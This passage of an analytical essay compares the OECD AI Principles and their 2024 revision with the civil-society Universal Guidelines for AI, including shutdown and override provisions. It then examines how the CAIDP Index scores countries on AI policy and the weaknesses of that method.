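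This qualifier concerns the main disagreement between the two frameworks on transparency. The coalition accepted that a person might not understand an explanation, but insisted that one must be possible. If nobody can explain how a model reaches its decisions, that is an objection to using the model under the Universal Guidelines, but an excuse for not explaining under the revised Principles. The OECD called the changes to this principle "clarifications", but the qualifier adds a new exception.

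Under a separate clause, AI actors should still give people adversely affected by a system information that enables them to challenge its output, and "where feasible and useful" does not apply to this clause. Unlike the 2019 version, it does not specify that the information must cover the factors and logic behind the output. A rejected borrower could reasonably argue that this is still implied, because nobody can challenge a decision without knowing what it was based on.

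The OECD also changed the risk to be managed from "bias" to "harmful bias", which it explained as bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or that reinforces stereotypes and inequalities. The coalition had already narrowed "bias" to "unfair bias" between its draft and its final text, and both terms require someone to decide which biases count.

The largest gain for the coalition's agenda is the new clause 1.4b. Mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that people can safely override, repair or decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour. It differs from the Termination Obligation in three respects:

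| | Termination Obligation | OECD clause 1.4b |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Human control is no longer possible | Risk of undue harm, or undesired behaviour |
| Force | The institution must terminate the system | Mechanisms should make intervention possible |
| Addressee | The institution that established the system | Nobody in particular |

The OECD's trigger is better because it applies while people still have control, when shutting a system down is most likely to work. It also covers a system that does harm while fully under control. The coalition's clause has more force because it creates a duty to terminate, whereas a company could satisfy 1.4b by building an off switch and never using it. The two would work well together, since an institution can hardly terminate a system unless someone has built the means to do so.

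The OECD attributed this clause to discussions of humans losing control over AI systems, notably at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom held in November 2023. The Termination Obligation is based on the same worry, and Rotenberg had recommended it as an answer to loss of control in the Carnegie Council interview a few months before the summit. But the OECD's explanation does not mention the Universal Guidelines. The OECD post on the update describes the Principles as addressing tangible risks "rather than hypothetical scenarios". That description fits poorly with the official reason for 1.4b, though the post carries a disclaimer that it may not reflect the organisation's views.

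### How much of this was civil society's doing

CSISAC's claim that civil society played "a key role" in developing the Principles also appears in EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019). The two notices are identical, so they count as one piece of testimony.

The dates are consistent with the claim. The draft that The Public Voice circulated on 9 October 2018, when AIGO had met only once, contains both "the factors, the logic" and a final human determination. Rotenberg then sat in the group for its remaining meetings. Civil society was also present at the committee stage. The World Privacy Forum's *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final* (2019) thanks CSISAC and The Public Voice for enabling its delegate to attend CDEP. This evidence shows that civil society had an opportunity to influence the OECD text.

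The shared words on transparency are weaker evidence of influence than they seem, because both texts may have drawn on earlier privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The phrase "meaningful information" is also in the OECD text but not in the Universal Guidelines. Eleven of the 23 countries with delegates on the OECD list of AIGO members belonged to the EU at the time, and the European Commission had two members, so many in the group knew the regulation. The OECD's staff were already using the word "factors" in October 2018. The Public Voice wrote that the elements of its transparency principle could be found in the GDPR and several older privacy laws.

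Of the possible sources considered here, only the Universal Guidelines use the OECD's exact phrase, "human determination". The GDPR's term is "human intervention", and TUAC, the trade unions' committee, asked for "human-in-command requirements". Any of AIGO's more than 50 experts could have suggested the phrase, but Rotenberg or Baleato seems the most likely source. If so, civil society's clearest influence on the Principles was this phrase, which appeared in an example of a safeguard until governments removed it five years later.

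The OECD also left out the ban on unitary scoring, which Rotenberg had told its officials was perhaps the most important of the guidelines. Civil society had "a key role" in the sense that it took part and probably supplied some language, but the claim is too strong if it means that civil society got governments to accept something they would otherwise have refused.

### EPIC's verdict after adoption

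In its announcement, EPIC praised the OECD Principles for making human rights and democratic values central. It also quoted Rotenberg's call in the New York Times for the United States to work with other democracies on "red lines for certain AI applications". Rotenberg presumably thought that the OECD text did not already contain such red lines.

Nine days later, on 31 May 2019, EPIC made the same point to the US government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had asked for comments on AI standards. EPIC (2019) urged it to begin implementing the OECD Principles and to "go further" by adopting the Universal Guidelines. It made sense to put the Principles first, because the United States had just endorsed them and EPIC could ask an American agency to honour its government's commitment. To argue for the Guidelines, EPIC could point only to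 their merits and their signatories.

NIST's *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* lists more than 90 submissions, including ones from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. According to EPIC's *NIST Publishes Plan For AI Technical Standards*, the resulting plan recommended more expertise in federal agencies, cooperation with the private sector, practical standards for trustworthy AI and engagement abroad. None of these recommendations was to adopt the Universal Guidelines.

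EPIC kept presenting the two frameworks together, recommending both to the National Security Commission on AI as a basis for American policy (EPIC, 2020) and asking federal agencies to rely on both in updating their AI research plan (EPIC, 2022). When the OECD opened its AI Policy Observatory in Paris in February 2020, Rotenberg praised the organisation's work on the Principles, according to EPIC (2020), and warned about the effects of AI decisions on employment, education and criminal justice.

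By 2023 he was describing the Guidelines as a supplement, telling the Carnegie Council that they were intended to cover much of the ground that the OECD Principles "simply did not reach". This describes the result accurately but simplifies the history, since CSISAC had planned to use the Guidelines as its main reference on AI at the OECD. They became a supplement partly because the OECD did not take up their most distinctive provisions.

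## How the CAIDP Index uses the OECD Principles to rate countries

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) rates governments on twelve questions about AI policy in a recurring report, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (the CAIDP Index). Two of the questions concern the OECD AI Principles. In the first edition, 25 of the 30 countries had endorsed the Principles, and CAIDP gave all 25 the same marks on both questions, so these questions did not affect their scores relative to each other.

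### From EPIC to CAIDP

After leaving EPIC, Rotenberg joined the Michael Dukakis Institute in Boston in the summer of 2020. He and the institute's director, Tuan Nguyen, launched CAIDP there. CAIDP is now a separate non-profit in Washington, DC, with Rotenberg as executive director.

CAIDP lists promoting the Universal Guidelines first among its goals. It also aims to monitor how governments implement the OECD Principles and UNESCO's Recommendation, and to support new legal frameworks such as the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation.

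Several people who had worked on the OECD text helped with the first edition. The research team included Wonki Min, who had chaired both AIGO and CDEP, and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum. Suso Baleato, who had represented CSISAC in AIGO with Rotenberg, was an outside reviewer. They knew the Principles unusually well, but they were judging governments by a text they had helped prepare.

### How a country gets its score

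For CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020), 23 volunteers studied the 25 largest economies and five smaller ones that they considered influential, such as Estonia and Singapore. They drafted a report on each country and discussed the drafts in weekly meetings. They used only public sources, including government documents, news articles and reports by civil society groups. On human rights, they deferred to Freedom House, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. They preferred publications in English and machine-translated some others.

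The researchers then answered twelve questions about each country. A Yes earned one point, a Partly half a point, and a No or Unclear nothing. CAIDP weighted the questions equally, added up the points and sorted the countries into five tiers. Tier I was the highest, and Tier III was in the middle of the distribution. CAIDP did not publish cut-off scores, but in the 2020 ranking Tier III began at 6.0 and Tier II at 8.5.

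The United States scored 7.5, which put it in Tier III:

| Question | What earned a Yes in 2020 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Endorsed the OECD/G20 AI Principles? | Formal endorsement | Yes (1) |
| 2. Implementing them? | Full implementation, which CAIDP found nowhere | Partly (0.5) |
| 3. Endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights? | Formal endorsement | Yes (1) |
| 4. Implementing it? | Wide recognition for defending human rights | Yes (1) |
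| 5. Meaningful public participation in AI policy? | Good opportunities to take part | Partly (0.5) |
| 6. AI policy documents available to the public? | Complete and accessible documents | Yes (1) |
| 7. Independent oversight of AI? | A body with a broad enough role | Partly (0.5) |
| 8. Fairness, accountability, transparency, rule of law and fundamental rights in national AI policy? | Explicit endorsement of these goals | Yes (1) |
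| 9. Legal right to algorithmic transparency? | Coverage by the GDPR or the Council of Europe's updated privacy convention | Partly (0.5) |
| 10. Support for the Universal Guidelines? | Nothing; limits on some uses of AI earned a Partly | Partly (0.5) |
| 11. Support for the Social Contract for the Age of AI? | Nothing; similar policies earned a Partly | No (0) |
| 12. Sponsored the privacy commissioners' AI resolutions of 2018 and 2020? | Sponsorship of both | No (0) |

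CAIDP's report on the United States suggests reasons for most of the half points, though it does not follow the twelve questions in order. Federal agencies had asked for public comment on AI policy, but the National Security Commission on AI had tried to keep its deliberations secret until EPIC sued and a court ruled against the commission. The country had no federal privacy agency and no general law on algorithmic transparency, though California had just passed a privacy act that covered the logic behind automated decisions. CAIDP presumably gave the half point for the Universal Guidelines because San Francisco and other cities had banned their agencies from using facial recognition.

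CAIDP reads the Universal Guidelines rather loosely for that half point. It wrote that they set red lines for citizen scoring, criminal sentencing and facial recognition for mass surveillance. Only the ban on scoring is in the text, although the ban on secret profiling arguably covers some face surveillance. CAIDP acknowledged that governments had no formal way to endorse the guidelines and said it was looking for policies in their spirit.

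The maximum score was 12, but no country scored above 10.5 because CAIDP gave none of them a Yes on questions 2, 10 or 11. Germany scored 10.5 and was the only country in Tier I.

### Endorsing the Principles and implementing them

CAIDP counted a country as having endorsed the OECD AI Principles if it belonged to the OECD, had signed the Recommendation as a non-member, or belonged to the G20, whose leaders had endorsed closely similar principles in June 2019. This test is broader than the OECD's own list of adherents. China, for example, earned a full point through its G20 membership.

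Five countries got a No: Kazakhstan, Rwanda, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand. Taiwan belongs to neither the OECD nor the G20, and its disputed diplomatic status makes joining international agreements hard, so this question partly measured a country's diplomatic position. Taiwan finished with 5.5 points, only half a point ahead of China, although CAIDP rated it higher on human rights and on independent oversight.

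Rating implementation took more research. CAIDP began with the OECD's tracking, which it found "mostly anecdotal and inconclusive", and then looked at government documents, news articles and reports by outside groups. A government could get credit for following the Principles without mentioning them. The British policy documents that CAIDP reviewed did not refer to them, but the United Kingdom still got a Partly. Every other country also got a Partly except Kazakhstan, which got a No.

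All 25 endorsers therefore received 1.5 points from the two OECD questions. These points made up a seventh of Germany's total and nearly a third of China's. Dropping both questions would not have changed the order of those 25 countries. Full marks on both would provide only a sixth of the maximum score. Question 8 overlaps with the Principles, but to answer it CAIDP looked for explicit goals in a country's own AI policy.

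Asking whether a country has endorsed the OECD AI Principles can be useful while some governments have not, because endorsing them is a simple way to gain a point. Once every government has endorsed them, the question adds the same point to every total and no longer helps distinguish countries. The question about the Universal Declaration had almost the same problem, since every country except Saudi Arabia got a Yes.

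### Changes across six editions

According to CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), the Index grew from 30 countries to 50 in the second edition, 75 in the third and 80 in the fourth and fifth. More than 1,000 participants in CAIDP's policy clinics, its training programme, contributed to the fifth edition.

CAIDP made its most visible scoring changes in the third edition, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023). It began to score governments on implementing UNESCO's Recommendation, and it tied the human rights score to Freedom House's ratings of Free, Partly Free and Not Free. The Freedom House rule was an improvement, because in 2020 CAIDP had given Rwanda a Yes for implementing the Universal Declaration, the same answer it gave Germany, although Freedom House classed Rwanda as Not Free. In the fourth edition, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic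 Values* (2024), CAIDP scored the UNESCO question in finer steps and added a resolution by privacy commissioners on generative AI.

CAIDP launched the sixth edition in Washington on 9 April 2026, at its *AI and Democratic Values Roundtable* (2026). A month later, Rotenberg (2026) presented the findings to a business school audience in Toronto in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*. The edition covers 90 countries in 1,739 pages. Rotenberg listed Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Tier I, France and Germany in Tier II, and China, India and Russia in Tier IV. South Korea, which CAIDP had named among the leaders in 2024 and 2025, was not on his Tier I list.

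The United States fell to Tier III, where it had also been in 2020. Rotenberg attributed the fall to the Trump administration's withdrawal from international bodies and its repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, suggested that state laws may have kept the country from falling further. Rotenberg said the administration had effectively abandoned its international commitments, including the OECD Principles, which the United States signed in 2019. But the country presumably still earns its full point for endorsing them, since a government can neglect a commitment without formally withdrawing from it.

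The 2026 list of questions also differs from the original. The Council of Europe's treaty is now tenth and UNESCO's Recommendation eleventh, replacing the Universal Guidelines and the Social Contract. CAIDP no longer asks about the Universal Guidelines, although promoting them is still the first of its stated goals. (Public participation appears twice in Rotenberg's list, probably by mistake.)

### Problems with the method

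Rotenberg recognised the main difficulty in the preface to the first edition: "Endorsement is easy to measure; implementation, not so much." The 2020 methodology does not list the steps that would move a country from Partly to Yes. Three years later, CAIDP gave Canada, France, Japan and Korea top marks for implementation because they were "central to the development and implementation of the first global framework", although helping to draft a text is not evidence of following it.

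Korea's top mark also looks awkward because Min, a former Korean vice-minister, sat on CAIDP's board from 2021 to 2023. CAIDP then printed his praise of the Index among the endorsements in its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2023). None of this shows that he influenced the score, and Korea did play a large part in the OECD's work. If CAIDP had published a test for implementation, it would have been easier to tell whether Korea earned its mark.

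*Measuring What Matters* (2025), which introduces an index of AI developers rather than countries, checks such judgements by measuring how often different raters agreed and how far the results depended on the researchers' choices. It also reports separately how much evidence was missing. CAIDP's weekly discussions may well have caught mistakes, but its 2020 methodology includes no comparable tests and scores both Unclear and No as zero.

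The first edition also contains arithmetic errors. Russia's twelve answers add up to 6.0, not the published 5.0, and a score of 6.0 would have moved it from Tier IV to Tier III. Italy's add up to 9.5, not 9.0. For Poland and Turkey, the total in the table of answers differs from the one in the ranking. CAIDP produced that edition in a few months with volunteers and has since reviewed its scores, but the errors matter because half a point can change a country's tier.

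Another problem is that CAIDP often gives credit for policy on paper. In 2020 it gave a Yes on algorithmic transparency to every country covered by the GDPR, and said it would look later at whether people could actually use the right. More recently, Rotenberg listed Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act among the reasons for the country's Tier I rating in 2026, although the bill had failed in Parliament. He also said the rating reflected existing strengths rather than comprehensive AI legislation, and Canada does have binding rules for automated decisions by federal agencies.

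CAIDP explained in 2020 that AI policy was new, so there was far more information about what governments intended than about what they had done. It recommended that governments set up independent agencies to report on progress every year. CAIDP's explanation was reasonable then but is less convincing now that the AI Act and other laws have begun to apply. CAIDP's own people have stressed the gap between intentions and actions. In the World Privacy Forum's *WPF commends CAIDP's AI and Democratic Values Index*, CAIDP's chair, Merve Hickok, said of the second edition that support for strong frameworks was global but that threats to fundamental rights were rising. In *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (2025), April Yoder, who edits the Index, and Randolph called the pace of implementation and enforcement the key challenge.

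CAIDP also grades governments on norms that it or its partners promote. In 2020 the clearest cases were the Universal Guidelines, which Rotenberg and Kisselburgh had helped to write, and the Social Contract, a set of goals from the Boston Global Forum, the Dukakis Institute's partner organisation. Without the questions on these two documents, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which scored zero on both, would have passed France and Spain and tied with Canada.

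CAIDP has since dropped both questions, but the treaty question raises a similar issue. CAIDP called for a binding AI convention in the third edition, campaigned for the Council of Europe's treaty and contributed to its drafting, and now scores governments on endorsing it. Anyone can check whether a government has signed, so the score can still be accurate, but the choice of questions reflects CAIDP's own programme. A government that regulates AI strictly at home but prefers not to join the treaty will lose a point that another organisation might not have deducted.

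CAIDP has been fairly open about its possible biases. In 2020 it said it was committed to democratic values and acknowledged that every survey contains bias in its focus, questions and methods. It defended its choice of standards by noting that the OECD Principles and the Universal Declaration are widely accepted. The donors it names are mostly individuals and foundations, and none are governments. In 2026 Rotenberg made the stronger claim that the Index relies on "objective, verifiable actions". That is a fair description of the endorsement questions, but not of those on implementation or meaningful participation.

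### The OECD's own index

On 19 February 2026, the OECD (2026) published a technical paper introducing the OECD.AI Index, which also tracks how countries implement the Recommendation. The two indexes have surprisingly little in common:

| | CAIDP Index | OECD.AI Index |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 90 in the 2026 edition | OECD members |
| Subject | Human rights, participation, oversight and transparency | The five recommendations to governments |
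| Method | Researchers answer twelve questions | Composite of 28 indicators |
| Main users | Policymakers, researchers and civil society | Policymakers |

The OECD built its index around the recommendations to governments, such as those on research and skills. CAIDP deliberately leaves out investment, patents, publications and effects on employment. A country with well-funded laboratories and little public consultation could therefore rightly score well with the OECD and badly with CAIDP.

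The OECD's index probably has the sounder statistics. According to NRAT, a Ukrainian repository of academic texts, the OECD calculated results for 2023 and 2024, tested how robust they were and found marked differences between countries. But the OECD has so far left out the five values-based principles, which civil society cared about most. It can add indicators later, but transparency may be harder to measure than research spending. The OECD also has a conflict of interest of its own, since the governments it measures are its members.

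For now, CAIDP's second question is the more direct attempt to judge whether governments follow the values-based principles, but it allows only three answers: Yes, Partly or No. Neither index shows how often people who lose a benefit because of an AI system get a usable explanation.

### What CAIDP still asks for

CAIDP's 2025 recommendations go beyond the OECD text. They call on governments to join the Council of Europe's binding treaty and to prohibit AI systems that undermine human rights and democratic values. They also call for a United Nations special rapporteur for AI and human rights. Yoder and Randolph added that the law should protect algorithmic transparency and people's ability to contest adverse outcomes, whereas the OECD only recommends that AI actors provide the information people need to contest them.

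CAIDP also goes further than the Universal Guidelines by asking for liability rules, which would determine who pays when an AI system causes harm.

The Termination Obligation is still on the list, now as part of human oversight throughout a system's life. The OECD's 2024 clause calls for the means to decommission a dangerous system, while CAIDP wants a duty to decommission it. However, none of the twelve questions in the 2026 Index specifically covers such a duty, so a government can reach Tier I without adopting one.
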